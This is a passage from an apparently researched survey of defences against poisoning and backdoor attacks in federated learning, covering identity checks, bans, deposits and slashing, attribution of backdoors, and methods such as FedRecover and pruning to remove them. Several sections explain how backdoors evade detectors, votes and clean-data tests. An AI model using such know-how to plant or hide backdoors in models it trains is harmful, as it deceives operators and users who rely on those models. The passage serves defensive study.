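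The researchers then added an identity check, which works like this:

1. The server creates a public master key and a secret one.
2. A client sends a text that identifies it, along with a commitment, a value that fixes a random choice without revealing it.
3. The server uses the master keys to derive a secret key for that identity. It sends the client this key and a random challenge.
4. The client uses its key to answer the challenge.
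5. The server checks the answer against the identity and the commitment. It refuses clients whose identities it has banned.

| Server's rule for combining updates | Final accuracy without the identity check | Final accuracy with the identity check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Krum | 50.5% | 74.0% |
| Trimmed mean | 58.1% | 74.6% |

The difference is large, but it depends on each person having only one identity, which the check doesn't prove. The check proves only that a client holds the key for a particular identity. In the demonstration, the client's identity was a random-looking string, and the server issued a key for it, so a banned attacker who could submit a new string would get a new key. Szeląg and colleagues acknowledge this limit and recommend the scheme for settings such as cloud systems, where identities may be harder to change.

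The attacks in this experiment damaged the model's general accuracy, so the experiment does not show how well the check works against backdoors. The detection step is also a poor basis for permanent bans. A server that disconnected clients whenever Krum or the trimmed mean left them out would eventually ban honest clients, and the identity check would then keep those clients out.

An identity check also cannot stop an attacker who takes over other people's devices, because each device has a genuine identity. If the server bans one of these devices, the ban falls on its owner. Fung and colleagues assume that attackers can get past account verification by taking over devices or creating false accounts.

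### Why bans need costly identities

Economists studied the same problem in online communities long before federated learning. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) models a large group whose members meet in random pairs and can cooperate or cheat. If both cooperate, each gains 1. If only one cheats, the cheater gains 2 and the other loses 1. If both cheat, each gains 0. Everyone can see what each pseudonym has done before.

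A mild punishment is enough when members cannot change their names. Members cooperate with everyone except those who broke the rules in the previous period. Cheating then brings a short-term gain but an equal or greater loss soon after, so almost everyone cooperates. If new names are free, however, a cheat can take one and return as a newcomer whom everybody trusts.

The group can prevent this by treating newcomers badly. Established members sometimes cheat them, and the newcomers put up with it until they have a record of their own. Starting again under a new name then costs something. Friedman and Resnick call this paying dues, and they prove that no other arrangement does substantially better in a large group whose members occasionally make mistakes. If a share α of the members leaves each period, the average gain per period is about:

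1 − α / (2 − α)

The average would be about 1 with permanent names, but it is about 0.95 with free names if 10% of members leave each period. Real newcomers bear much of this loss, although they have done nothing wrong.

If new clients start with a reputation of 0.5 and one attack lowers it to 0.25, an attacker that can freely rejoin as a new client will return to 0.5. A reputation below the starting value therefore doesn't deter attacks. The server would have to start every client near the bottom of the scale, but a client that started at 0.05 and whose reputation grew by 10% each round would need 25 rounds to reach 0.5.

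A hospital in a long-running project can wait that long, but phones that take part only once can't. A server that gave such newcomers very little weight would learn very little from anyone. Bans and reputations are therefore much more useful against institutions than against anonymous phones.

The operator can also charge for identities. Friedman and Resnick show that an entry fee can deter people from changing names, but a fee high enough to deter rich cheats may exclude honest participants with less money. Some honest participants may also be unable to afford a deposit, even if only cheats forfeit it. Another option is to tie each identity to something that is hard to replace, such as a hospital's legal registration or a device authenticated by its hardware.

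Permanent identities need not reveal who someone is. Friedman and Resnick propose that a trusted intermediary give each person one pseudonym per community, using a cryptographic method called a blind signature to sign the pseudonym without seeing it. They compare this to signing a sealed envelope in which the person has put a new pseudonym and a sheet of carbon paper. The intermediary checks who sent the envelope and signs the outside, and the carbon paper copies the signature onto the pseudonym.

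A federation could use this to give each hospital one pseudonym, so that a ban would last even though the server did not know which hospital it had banned. Each hospital should wait a random time before using its pseudonym, because otherwise the intermediary could match each new pseudonym to the latest request. With only ten hospitals, the server might still guess from the updates which hospital was using each pseudonym.

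### Appeals and readmission

A client can only contest a penalty if it knows about it. The operator should tell the client which rounds and which test led to the penalty, and someone who did not make the original decision should review the case. The operator can leave out details that would help an attacker evade the test, but the reviewer should see them. A hospital could let an auditor examine its data on site without sending the data to the server.

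The reviewer can't simply accept that the poisoning was an accident. Friedman and Resnick point out that if a group excuses mistakes, cheats will claim to have made one. In their model, the group briefly punishes everyone, including those who made honest mistakes, and then cooperates again. This supports temporary suspensions over permanent bans where new identities are hard to obtain. However, cheating once in the model brings only a small gain. A single successful backdoor could be worth more to an attacker than years of further participation, in which case a short suspension would not deter them.

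Probation is a natural way to readmit excluded clients, but it may not reliably separate honest clients from attackers. Suppose the operator requires 20 consecutive rounds without a flag. An honest client with typical data, wrongly flagged in 1% of rounds, would pass 82% of the time, while one with unusual data, flagged in 18% of rounds, would pass only 2% of the time. An attacker who trained honestly for those 20 rounds could pass as often as the honest client with typical data.

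The operator should readmit clients based on evidence from a source other than the original detector. For a client with unusual data, this could be an auditor's report that the data are genuine. For a client that had poisoned data, it could be a test showing that the client's newly trained model no longer responds to the trigger. The server can then limit the length of the client's updates and slowly raise the client's weight in the aggregation, so that a mistaken readmission does less damage.

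Nobody can review millions of phones individually, but a server that keeps records of them can let flags and suspensions expire automatically. Attackers will benefit too, but those who can easily get a new identity would have returned anyway.

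## Fines and deposits

An attacker who has already planted a backdoor may not care about a ban from later rounds, but may still care about losing a deposit. Whether deposits deter an attack depends on how reliably the operator can tell attackers from honest clients.

### How BlockFLA collects a fine

BlockFLA, which Desai and colleagues built in 2020, stores its deposits and evidence on two blockchains. A blockchain is a record that many computers hold copies of, so that no single party can secretly change it. Anyone can read BlockFLA's public blockchain, where a smart contract (a program that pays out money under fixed rules) holds the deposits. Only members can use the private one, which does the server's job of combining updates. The system works as follows:

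1. Each client pays a deposit into the smart contract.
2. In every round, the client sends its update to the private blockchain and stores a copy in a secure cloud log. It also publishes the update's hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any number in the update changes. The hash doesn't reveal the update, but it stops the client from swapping in a harmless one later.
3. Any client that suspects another can accuse it. The private blockchain recalculates the hashes from the accused client's stored updates, and the contract fines the accused if they don't match the published ones.
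4. If the hashes match, the accuser receives a one-time link to the stored updates, replays the training and runs an attribution algorithm.
5. If the algorithm finds that the accused planted a backdoor, the accused loses its deposit and the contract divides the money among the other clients. Otherwise the accuser loses its own deposit.
6. When training ends, the other clients get their deposits back along with a reward, which is larger for clients that sent their updates quickly.

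The public blockchain stores only hashes because it is slow and anyone can read it. Uploading 300 million weights took more than 1,300 seconds on an Ethereum blockchain and 64 seconds on the private one. Publishing a hash took 35 to 75 seconds and cost about 0.0005 ether, Ethereum's currency, after the first round.

Returning the deposits when training ends conflicts with the aim of punishing attackers later, because the contract has nothing left to confiscate if someone discovers the backdoor six months afterwards. The operator would have to hold the deposits for longer, which costs even honest clients money. At 5% interest, a client loses $70 by having $1,400 locked up for a year.

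The rule for accusers is also too harsh. Suppose there are 100 clients and the contract divides a confiscated deposit equally among the other 99. An accuser risks its whole deposit to gain one ninety-ninth of someone else's, so an accusation pays only if the accuser is more than 99% sure. If the accuser received half the deposit instead, being 67% sure would be enough.

A client could also make a false accusation just to see a competitor's updates, forfeiting one deposit. An independent auditor could do the replay instead, so no client would have to see another's updates. The attribution algorithm needs everyone's updates anyway, because it ranks the clients against one another.

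### Ranking clients by the weights that matter

The algorithm assumes that the verifiers know the trigger, the class the attacker added it to and the class the attacker wanted. In the experiments, the trigger was a small plus sign that made the model classify dogs as horses. The verifiers work as follows:

1. They add the trigger to clean pictures of dogs and label them as horses.
2. They rebuild the global model round by round from the stored updates, and calculate its loss on these pictures after each round. If the loss falls, the backdoor has become stronger.
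3. For each round in which the loss fell, they find the weights that matter most to the backdoor. They use the empirical Fisher information, which for a single weight wⱼ is the average squared gradient over the N pictures: Fⱼ = (1/N) · Σᵢ (∂ℓᵢ/∂wⱼ)². A weight with a high value has a strong effect on the backdoor.
4. They keep the 1,000 weights with the highest values, out of about 1.2 million, and measure the length of each client's update on these weights alone.
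5. They average these lengths over the rounds and rank the clients. To decide how many of the top clients to accuse, they have to assume a number of attackers.

Desai and colleagues tested the algorithm on CIFAR-10 in four settings.

| Clients | Attackers | Data | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1 | IID | The attacker ranked first by a wide margin |
| 10 | 1 | Non-IID | The attacker ranked first with 0.78, and the next client had 0.67 |
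| 100 | 10 | IID | The top ten were all attackers |
| 100 | 10 | Non-IID | Four of the top five were attackers, and places six to ten were all honest |

In the last setting, an operator who fined the top ten clients would punish six honest clients and miss six attackers. Desai and colleagues suspect that the scores vary more when there are many clients with non-IID data.

Another possible cause is that the algorithm measures the length of an update but not its direction. Suppose two weights matter to the backdoor. An attacker sends (3, 4) for them, and an honest client with many correctly labelled dogs pushes the model back with (−3, −4). Both updates have a length of 5, so both clients get the same score. FLForensics avoids this problem because its influence scores are negative for clients that made the mistake less likely.

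### When a deposit deters an attacker

Desai and colleagues call their penalties an efficient deterrent, but their experiments measured speed and attribution, not deterrence. To calculate what deterrence requires, suppose a client that completes training earns a reward R, and a fined client loses both R and its deposit D. The chance of a fine is p for a guilty client and q for an honest one. A successful attacker gains G and keeps it even if caught.

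| Choice | Average payoff |
| --- | --- |
| Train honestly | R − q(R + D) |
| Plant a backdoor | G + R − p(R + D) |
| Stay out | 0 |

Honest training pays better than the attack if:

(p − q)(R + D) > G

Fines for honest clients weaken deterrence, because a client that may lose its deposit anyway has less reason to behave.

In BlockFLA's large non-IID test, fining the top ten clients would penalise four of the ten attackers and six of the 90 honest clients, so p = 4/10, q = 6/90 and p − q = 1/3. If an attack is worth $500 and the reward is $100, R + D must exceed $500 ÷ 1/3 = $1,500, so the deposit must exceed $1,400.

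At a deposit of $1,400, an honest client has a one in 15 chance of losing $1,500, so its average loss is $100, which equals its whole reward. Honest clients would therefore lose money on average by joining if the deposit were large enough to deter attackers.

Honest clients have a reason to join only if q(R + D) is less than R. A deposit can satisfy this condition and deter attackers only if:

p / q > 1 + G / R

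With these amounts, a deposit works only if a guilty client is more than six times as likely to be fined as an honest one. In the BlockFLA test, a guilty client was exactly six times as likely to be fined, so no deposit would work. With better attribution, a deposit can work, as the table shows for the same G and R.

| Who is fined | p | q | Deposit must exceed | Honest client's average loss at that deposit |
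| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Top ten in the non-IID test | 40% | 6.7% | $1,400 | $100 |
| Top five in the non-IID test | 40% | 1.1% | $1,186 | $14 |
| Top ten in an invented test, eight of them attackers | 80% | 2.2% | $543 | $14 |
| Top ten in the IID test | 100% | 0% | $400 | $0 |

Fining only the top five clients in the non-IID test would catch just as many attackers and spare five honest clients. The operator can't know beforehand where the ranking stops being reliable, but this result is a good reason to fine only the clients with the strongest evidence against them, even if some attackers avoid a fine.

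These results depend on several assumptions:

- **Someone always discovers the backdoor and accuses the right clients.** If the chance of a discovery is only 50%, the deposit in the first row must exceed $2,900. An honest client's average loss stays at $100, because it also faces a fine only half as often.
- **The error rates from one experiment apply elsewhere.** The values of p and q come from a single result with ten attackers, and a lone attacker might be easier or harder to identify.
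- **All honest clients face the same risk.** In practice, errors fall mostly on clients with unusual data. A children's hospital with a 30% chance of a wrongful fine would lose $450 on average with a $1,400 deposit, and would probably be among the first to leave.
- **Clients care only about their average payoff.** Many honest clients would turn down even a small chance of losing $1,500 for a reward of $100.
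- **Every attacker gains $500.** If ten attackers share a single gain of $500, each has less to gain from the attack, and a deposit of just over $50 is enough.

Deposits can work well against an attacker who needs many Sybils, since each Sybil puts another deposit at risk. They offer less protection against model replacement, which may need only one client.

### Attackers whom fines don't deter

An attacker may want something other than the federation's rewards. Suppose a backdoor in a bank's model would let someone obtain $100,000 in fraudulent loans. With the error rates from BlockFLA's non-IID test, R + D would have to exceed $300,000 to deter them, and an honest client would lose $20,000 on average. Someone who wants to sabotage a competitor or a government may accept any loss they can afford.

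A deposit also limits the fine to what the client has already paid. A contract may allow larger claims, but only against someone the operator can identify. A high deposit can exclude poorer honest clients without keeping out rich attackers. *Decentralized Federated Learning Based on Committees and Blockchain* (Yang, 2022) describes an attacker who registers many accounts, uses their large deposits to win control of the committee that runs the federation, and then withdraws the money. The attack costs almost nothing because, once the attacker controls the committee, no one else can confiscate the deposits. Yang's committee elections therefore give more weight to the accuracy of a candidate's past models than to the size of its deposit.

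Attackers who take over other people's devices lose no money, because the owner pays the fine. In *Defending Against Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning with Blockchain*, Dong, Wang and colleagues (2023) acknowledge that clients may be compromised in this way but treat them as malicious for simplicity. A fine may encourage owners to protect their devices, but it could also punish an organisation whose users had submitted poisoned data, as in the ProtegoFed experiments.

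Dividing confiscated deposits among the other clients gives them a reason to frame someone. A $1,400 deposit would bring each of the others about $14 in a federation of 100 clients, but $350 in a federation of five hospitals. The operator could avoid this incentive by paying the money to a charity or to an insurance fund for wrongly fined clients.

### Fines decided by a vote

In Dong and colleagues' scheme, clients vote on each new model and the result decides who pays. In every round, some clients are proposers, who train the model, and others are voters. All of them stake tokens, meaning that they put up a deposit for that round. The scheme then works as follows:

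1. A smart contract combines the proposers' updates into a candidate model.
2. Each voter tests the candidate on its own private data. It votes to accept the candidate if its score is at least 95% of the previous round's score.
3. If most voters accept, the candidate becomes the global model and the proposers get their stakes back. They also share any money left from earlier fines on proposers.
4. If the voters reject the candidate or the vote is tied, the federation discards it and every proposer loses its stake.
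5. Voters on the losing side forfeit their stakes to those on the winning side.
6. A client that can no longer afford a stake leaves the federation permanently.

Dong and colleagues prove that dishonest voting loses money on average. Let r be the share of voters who are malicious and γ the stake. If r is below one half, each malicious voter loses γ. If r is above one half, the malicious voters win and divide the honest voters' stakes, so each gains γ(1 − r)/r. Averaging over all values of r from 0 to 1 gives:

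−0.5γ + (ln 2 − 0.5)γ ≈ −0.31γ

The average gives every value of r equal weight, although Dong and colleagues assume elsewhere that fewer than half the clients are malicious. The proof also assumes that honest voters all vote the same way, and it doesn't cover proposers, the ones who can plant a backdoor.

The simulations had 50 clients, each starting with 64 tokens. In each round, five clients proposed and the other 45 voted. The malicious proposers trained on wrong labels to make the model worse in general. With 40% of clients malicious, final accuracy on a loan-default task was 95.5% with the scheme and 70.9% with FedAvg, compared with 97.5% when no client was malicious. The scheme also worked on non-IID chest X-rays.

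Honest proposers lost tokens too, because everyone who proposes in a rejected round pays. When 30% of clients are malicious, an honest proposer has a 78% chance of sharing its round with at least one malicious proposer, although the voters don't reject every such round. The stake in the X-ray experiments was 32 tokens, so two rejected rounds could use up a client's initial balance. Dong and colleagues found that large stakes could remove honest clients along with malicious ones, while small stakes slowed training.

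The scheme gives almost no protection against backdoors. A voter whose previous score was 90% accepts any model that scores at least 85.5%, and a backdoor usually lowers accuracy by far less than those 4.5 points. The voters would approve the backdoored model, and the attacker would get its stake back.

Worse, the scheme can fine the voters who notice the backdoor. Suppose three hospitals see that the model now misreads a rare kind of scan and vote against the model. The other 42 voters have no such scans and vote in favour. The three hospitals then lose their stakes even though they were right, so next time they have a financial reason to vote with the majority.

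### Deductions that grow with each offence

In Yang's scheme, an elected committee tests every client's model on an agreed set of examples and treats a client as malicious if its model's accuracy is too far below the median. The client loses 2ˣ units of its deposit for its xth offence, so the fine doubles each time. A client that promises an update but doesn't send it loses a fixed amount, generally 8% of the maximum deposit. The table shows the totals for an invented deposit of 1,000 units, assuming this is also the maximum.

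| Number of offences | Total lost for low-quality models | Total lost for missing updates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 | 80 |
| 4 | 30 | 320 |
| 8 | 510 | 640 |
| 9 | 1,000 | 720 |

The scheme is lenient towards clients that make occasional mistakes. An honest client flagged in 1% of rounds would take about 900 rounds to reach nine offences and lose its whole deposit, but a client with unusual data that was flagged in 18% of rounds would lose it in about 50 rounds. The scheme is also too lenient towards an attacker who needs only one round to plant a backdoor, because the fine for a first offence is 2 units.

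Yang admits that the committee's accuracy test can stop only "low-level attacks". The test can also discourage honest work. Training the global model on a client's own data tends to lower the model's score, so the client does best by sending the model back unchanged. Yang measured the system's speed and the effect of adding noise for privacy, but did not test the penalties.

### Paying only for good updates

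Instead of taking deposits, an operator can withhold payment for poor work. Commey, Sarpong and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian Incentive Mechanism for Poison-Resilient Federated Learning*, model each round as a game in which the server doesn't know which clients are malicious. The server tests every client's model on 200 private examples. It pays the client and includes the model in the average only if the loss is below a threshold.

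In their example, a client receives 10 if its model passes, and training costs it 2. An honest client whose model always passes earns 8 per round. A malicious client whose model never passes loses 2, so it would do better to train honestly or not take part. Honest clients actually earned between 7.56 and 7.79 on average, which implies that the server rejected about 2% to 4% of their updates. A client whose unusual data made its model pass less than 20% of the time would lose money and have no reason to stay.

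Commey and colleagues prove that poisoning is unprofitable if it clearly raises the loss on clean data. In their experiments, the attackers shifted every label by one, which clearly raises this loss. With half the clients malicious, their method's final accuracy on handwritten digits was 96.7%, compared with 43.5% for FedAvg. They leave backdoors to future work.

A backdoored model usually passes a test on clean data, so the attacker would earn 8 plus the value of the backdoor. In the deterrence condition, p and q are nearly equal, and no fine or payment is large enough to make up for that. Even perfect detection would deter only attacks worth less than 10, because the client has no deposit to lose.

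The loss threshold in the experiments was also very loose, at 2.5. If the server used the standard cross-entropy loss, a model that gave each of the ten digits a probability of 10% would have a loss of −ln 0.1, or about 2.3, and the server would pay for it even though it had learned nothing.

Another approach is to pay clients according to how well their updates agree with one another, so the server needs no test data. *Knowledge-Free Correlated Agreement for Incentivizing Federated Learning* (2026) tested this on language model fine-tuning by comparing the signs of clients' updates. Honest clients earned about 0.21 to 0.45, clients that sent zeros or random numbers earned nothing on average, and clients that reversed every sign lost about 0.37 to 0.46. This works well against crude sabotage and against free-riders, who want to be paid without training. But an attacker who trained mostly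 on ordinary data and added a few poisoned examples might still agree with honest clients on most signs and receive most of the payment.

*ZK-HybridFL* (2026) combines checks on clients' updates with deposits. In a simulation, honest and faulty clients each started with half of the staked money, and the faulty clients' share fell to 15% as the system rejected invalid updates and fined their senders. The checks caught clients that re-sent old updates with small alterations or sent updates too small to matter, which is a different problem from backdoors.

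### Penalties that are too weak or too strong

A fine can also discourage useful cooperation between clients. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Gaming and Cooperation in Federated Learning*, study this with a simple formula for a client's payoff:

U = V − αE

V is what the client gains from an action before penalties, E is how much the action exposes it to penalties, and α is the strength of the penalties. Kim and colleagues define two thresholds for α. Below α_min, clients still profit from harmful gaming, which means raising the score the server measures while making the model worse for its users. Above α_benign, clients even give up cooperation that would improve the model.

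They prove that a strong enough penalty deters harmful gaming if the gaming exposes the client to more penalties than some acceptable alternative does. They also state that α_min is never higher than α_benign, so the operator can choose a strength between the two. Their argument doesn't establish this, and it allows for cases where no such strength exists.

An invented example shows how the order can reverse. Suppose harmful gaming earns a client $500 and adds 1/3 to its probability of being fined. The fine must then exceed $1,500 to deter the gaming. Suppose also that two hospitals could improve the model by agreeing on a common way to prepare their scans, which would be worth $50 to each. Their updates would become more similar, adding 1/10 to each hospital's probability of being fined. The hospitals would cooperate only if the fine were below $500, so any fine large enough to deter the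 gaming would also deter their cooperation.

The theory also applies only loosely to backdoors. A client that plants a backdoor without raising its measured score isn't gaming under Kim and colleagues' definition. If it is as exposed to penalties as an honest client, raising α makes no difference.

### What the proofs and simulations cover

The proofs in this area hold at most for attackers who behave as the models assume, and the experiments mostly used attacks that are easier to detect than a backdoor.

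| Scheme | What is proved | What the experiments tested |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BlockFLA | Nothing about deterrence | Speed, and attribution of a backdoor with a known trigger |
| Staked voting | Dishonest voters lose money on average | Attacks that lower accuracy |
| Escalating deductions | Nothing about deterrence | Speed and privacy noise |
| Bayesian payments | Poisoning doesn't pay if it clearly raises the loss on clean data | Mislabelling of all classes |
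| Penalty thresholds | A strong enough penalty deters gaming that exposes clients to more penalties | Gaming of the server's scores |

All the attackers in the experiments were programs that followed fixed instructions and could not decide that an attack was too expensive. The experiments therefore show how the schemes redistribute money, but not how people would respond to them.

Collecting fines and paying rewards can be inexpensive. *SettleFL* (Liang, Hua and colleagues, 2026) settled the rewards for 50 rounds on a blockchain for about $4 in total, and worked with up to 800 participants. It fines a server that cheats clients of their rewards, and participants who make false challenges. It does not decide what each client deserves, so an operator would still need a reliable way to identify attackers.

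### What live networks penalise

Some public training networks already confiscate deposits, a penalty they call slashing. The company Prime Intellect trains language models with computers that strangers contribute. To train INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion weights, contributors ran the current model on mathematics and programming problems and sent back its answers. The company's own trusted computers then used these answers to update the model (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, *INTELLECT-2*).

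Validators check the contributors' work in several ways.

| Check | What it is meant to catch |
| --- | --- |
| Compare a compressed record of the model's internal calculations with a recalculation | Use of the wrong model or a cheaper, less precise version |
| Check that each answer ends naturally or reaches the maximum length | Answers cut short to save computing time |
| Examine how likely the model was to choose each word | Answers written by a smaller model |
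| Recalculate which problems the contributor should have received | Contributors that choose easy problems |
| Check file formats and the range of reported values | Broken files and impossible rewards |

The validators can check the internal calculations up to 100 times faster than a contributor can generate the answers, and save more time by checking only a random sample. In a later project, SYNTHETIC-2, several computers ran different parts of one model. If the final result failed the check, Prime Intellect replayed the work part by part to find and slash the first computer that had gone wrong.

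This is much stronger evidence than an unusual update, because a validator can repeat the assigned work and compare the results. In federated learning, the server can't repeat a client's training without the client's private data. These checks show whether contributors did the work, but they don't search the trained model for a backdoor. The check on reported values would also miss a false reward within the permitted range, which could in principle teach the model an unwanted behaviour. Jaghouar and colleagues reduce the risk of a direct attack by letting only trusted computers change the weights.

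The FLock network is closer to ordinary federated learning. Clients must stake tokens to take part, according to FLock's *Federated Machine Learning on Blockchain*, and the network's FL Alliance uses Dong and colleagues' voting scheme. FLock's *Staking and Role Assignment* explains that the blockchain randomly assigns clients to train or vote, and that voters test the combined model on private data. Clients gain or lose stake depending on the majority vote, and FLock's *Deep Dive* says that malicious clients will eventually be removed.

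FLock's *Blockchain Layer* lists the attacks the network is meant to resist, including fake identities, free-riding and model poisoning. It describes poisoning as the use of biased or corrupted data to make the model perform worse, and doesn't mention backdoors. A client that planted a backdoor without lowering the model's overall score could therefore keep its stake and collect a reward.

FLock could improve its chances of catching such a client by having voters compare the errors in each class, as BaFFLe does, since they already run the model on their own data. It would also need to stop fining voters in the minority, at least when they can show an auditor the examples that made them object.

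## Removing the backdoor from the model

Barring the attackers stops new malicious updates, but the global model keeps what it learned from the old ones. The backdoor may fade as honest clients continue training, or it may survive for hundreds of rounds. Lian and colleagues define its persistence as the attack success rate after t rounds in which only honest clients have trained:

persistence after t rounds = attack success rate of w_(T+t)

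Here T is the last round in which the server used a malicious update. Lian and colleagues want researchers to report main-task accuracy for the same round, because a model that has become worse at everything may also lose its backdoor. A high success rate while the attackers are still active does not show whether the backdoor will persist after they stop. Lian and colleagues reviewed 19 studies of multi-client backdoors, and 12 of them did not measure what happened after the attack stopped.

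In some published tests, the backdoor still succeeded often after many honest rounds. In an attack called FCBA, 14 malicious clients each train on a different combination of four trigger parts. After 120 honest rounds, its success rate was 99.5% on MNIST, 79.5% on CIFAR-10 and 57.8% on GTSRB, a collection of German traffic signs. Lian and colleagues also ran their own tests with four attackers among 100 clients. The server picked ten clients at random in each of 200 rounds and used no defence.

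| Dataset and network | Attack success when the attack ended | After 100 honest rounds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST, simple network | 99.3% | 97.5% |
| MNIST, convolutional network | 92.0% | 67.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST, convolutional network | 94.4% | 79.3% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 87.0% | 53.2% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-11 | 81.1% | 60.8% |

If the backdoor in the ResNet-18 row kept fading at the same proportional rate, its success rate would take about 580 rounds to fall to 5%. Persistence also depended on the attackers' timing. When they concentrated the same expected number of malicious updates in 20 rounds, the backdoor's success rate was slightly higher at first (92.0%) but fell to 32.0% after 100 honest rounds. A slow attack may therefore leave the operator with more of the backdoor to remove than a sudden one.

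### Why honest training can leave a backdoor intact

Training changes a weight only if the weight affects the model's error on the training data. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) describes backdoor neurons that activate on the trigger but not on ordinary inputs. Suppose such a neuron has an activation of 4 when the trigger is present and 0 otherwise, and its connection to the class "bird" has a weight of 3. The trigger then adds 4 × 3 = 12 to the score for "bird".

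The gradient for that connection is the neuron's activation multiplied by the error in the "bird" score. On honest clients' pictures the activation is 0, so the gradient is 0 however large the error is, and the weight stays at 3 no matter how many rounds of honest training follow.

Most backdoors are less isolated than this. If the neuron also responds weakly to ordinary pictures, honest training will change its weights and may weaken the backdoor by accident. Honest clients that hold correctly labelled examples of the trigger also counteract the backdoor, as in the RoFL tests.

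Further training by honest clients can weaken a backdoor, but this is slow late in training because their updates are small. In *FedUP*, Romandini, Borcea and colleagues (2025) removed the attackers from a federation and let the honest clients train for ten more rounds. The backdoor weakened but did not disappear. It weakened more when the clients had non-IID data, probably because their varied updates disturbed more of the weights.

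### Retraining from scratch

The most thorough repair is to discard the model and train a new one without the attackers. This keeps malicious updates out of the new model, provided that the operator has identified every attacker. FLForensics missed two of 20 attackers in one CIFAR-10 test, and those two could plant the backdoor again during retraining.

Clients do most of the work of retraining. Cao and colleagues trained their MNIST model for 2,000 rounds, so each remaining client would have to take part in 2,000 more. Hospitals might agree to this, but many of the phones that trained the original model may no longer be available. Clients can reduce the number of rounds by training longer in each one. With 50 batches of examples per round instead of one, retraining needed 35% less communication than FedRecover, the method Cao and colleagues propose to reduce clients' work, but more than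 30 times as much computation.

### FedRecover: estimating what honest clients would send

A server that has stored every update can retrain without the clients' help by starting again and applying only the honest updates. When Cao and colleagues did this, the resulting models were little better than random guessing. The clients had computed each stored update from the old global model's weights, and the new model's weights soon differ from those because the attackers' updates are missing.

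FedRecover corrects the stored updates for this difference. In its setting, each client sends a gradient, which the server multiplies by the learning rate and subtracts from the model. The server estimates a client's new gradient as:

ĝ = ḡ + H · (ŵ − w̄)

ḡ is the client's stored gradient from the same round of the original training, w̄ is the global model from that round, and ŵ is the model under repair. H is the Hessian, which describes how the gradient changes with the weights.

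Suppose a model has one weight and a client's gradient is the current weight minus 10, so the client's data fit best when the weight is 10. In one round of the original training the weight was 4, so the client sent −6. In the same round of the repair the weight is 3. If H is 1, the estimate is −6 + 1 · (3 − 4) = −7, which is what the client would have sent. Reusing the stored gradient unchanged would give −6.

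The server can estimate H from rounds in which the client sent real gradients during both the original training and the repair. If the weight was 2.0 in one and 2.5 in the other, and the client sent −8.0 and −7.5, the gradient changed by 0.5 when the weight changed by 0.5, so H is 1. A real network has far too many weights for the server to store the whole Hessian, so FedRecover uses L-BFGS, a standard optimisation algorithm, to estimate the product H · (ŵ − w̄) directly from a few such comparisons (Cao and colleagues used two).

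Estimation errors accumulate, so the server asks clients for exact updates at certain times:

1. **At the start.** All remaining clients train normally for the first 20 rounds, which gives the server its first comparisons.
2. **At regular intervals.** They train again in every tenth round.
3. **When an estimate looks too large.** If any number in a client's estimated update exceeds a threshold, that client computes the real one. The server sets the threshold so that at most one in a million of the numbers in the stored honest updates exceeds it in any round.
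4. **At the end.** All remaining clients train in the last five rounds. On a dataset of shopping records, leaving out this step raised the error rate from 13% to 18%.

Over 2,000 rounds, the scheduled requests require 20 + 197 + 5 = 222 rounds of work from each client, 88.9% less than retraining. In one backdoor recovery experiment, individual clients did between 88.5% and 88.9% less work, so the server rarely needed the extra requests for large estimates.

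On MNIST, with 40 malicious clients out of 100 and the trimmed mean as the server's averaging rule, the backdoor's success rate was 1.00 before the repair. FedRecover reduced it to 0.01, with an error rate of 0.07 on ordinary pictures. Retraining gave the same two results, but FedRecover required 88% less work from the clients on average.

FedRecover also tolerated mistakes in the list of attackers. Cao and colleagues varied the detector's false negative and false positive rates from 0 to 50%, and the recovered model was as accurate as a retrained one except when the server used FedAvg and the detector had missed at least 40% of the attackers. Most of these tests used an attack that damages general accuracy. In one backdoor test, the missed attackers enlarged their updates to compensate for the attackers that had been removed, and the backdoor still failed. But the server was using the trimmed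 mean, which handles enlarged updates well. A missed client that sent poisoned updates of ordinary size might be more effective.

Cao and colleagues prove that FedRecover's model stays close to the retrained one if the loss is strongly convex and the estimation errors are bounded. Deep networks don't meet the first condition, so the experiments are the main evidence. FedRecover also needs a complete archive of updates, which took up to 200 GB in the experiments. Cao and colleagues estimate that a million phones that each take part in 100 rounds would require about 100 TB, even with a small network. The archive carries the same privacy risk as the one FLForensics uses, and a server with ordinary secure aggregation cannot create it.

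### Pruning neurons and weights

Pruning means setting some of a network's weights to zero, and engineers normally use it to make networks smaller. If a backdoor depends on neurons that ordinary inputs leave idle, pruning those neurons should remove it. The server has no representative data to identify them, so Wu and colleagues ask the clients:

1. Each client runs the model on its own data and ranks the neurons in the last convolutional layer by average activation. In a simpler version, it votes to keep or remove each neuron.
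2. The server averages the rankings or counts the votes, then removes neurons one after another, starting with the least active. It stops when accuracy on a small validation set falls too far.
3. The clients may train the pruned model for about ten rounds to recover some of the lost accuracy.
4. The server calculates the mean and standard deviation of the weights in the pruned layer and sets any weight far from the mean to zero.

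The operator doesn't need to know who the attackers are. A malicious client can lie about its activations, but averaging the clients' rankings limits its influence. Suppose a layer has 50 neurons and nine honest clients give a backdoor neuron rank 1 (least active). If one attacker ranks it 50, its average rank is 5.9 and it will still be among the first neurons removed.

Pruning alone often failed. Wu and colleagues tested 18 backdoors on MNIST, each of which made the model read one digit as another. Pruning by ranking brought the attack success rate below 10% in only five cases, and pruning by vote in seven. In the other cases, some of the neurons the backdoor used were also needed to recognise ordinary digits, so pruning sharply reduced accuracy before it removed the backdoor.

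Removing extreme weights was the decisive step. On Fashion-MNIST, the full method without extra training cut the average attack success rate from 99.7% to 1.9%, but main-task accuracy fell by 5.5 percentage points. With extra training, accuracy fell by only 1.7 points, but the backdoor worked 6.4% of the time on average and 17.1% in the worst case. The attacker took part in this extra training and partly restored the backdoor, which is why the server removes extreme weights last.

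FedUP uses the list of attackers to choose weights more precisely. It needs only the clients' models from the latest round:

1. The server averages the honest clients' models and, separately, the malicious clients' models.
2. It scores each weight by the squared difference between the two averages, multiplied by the weight's value in the global model.
3. In each convolutional or fully connected layer, it sets the highest-scoring weights of the honest average to zero.
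4. The honest clients train the result for a few rounds.

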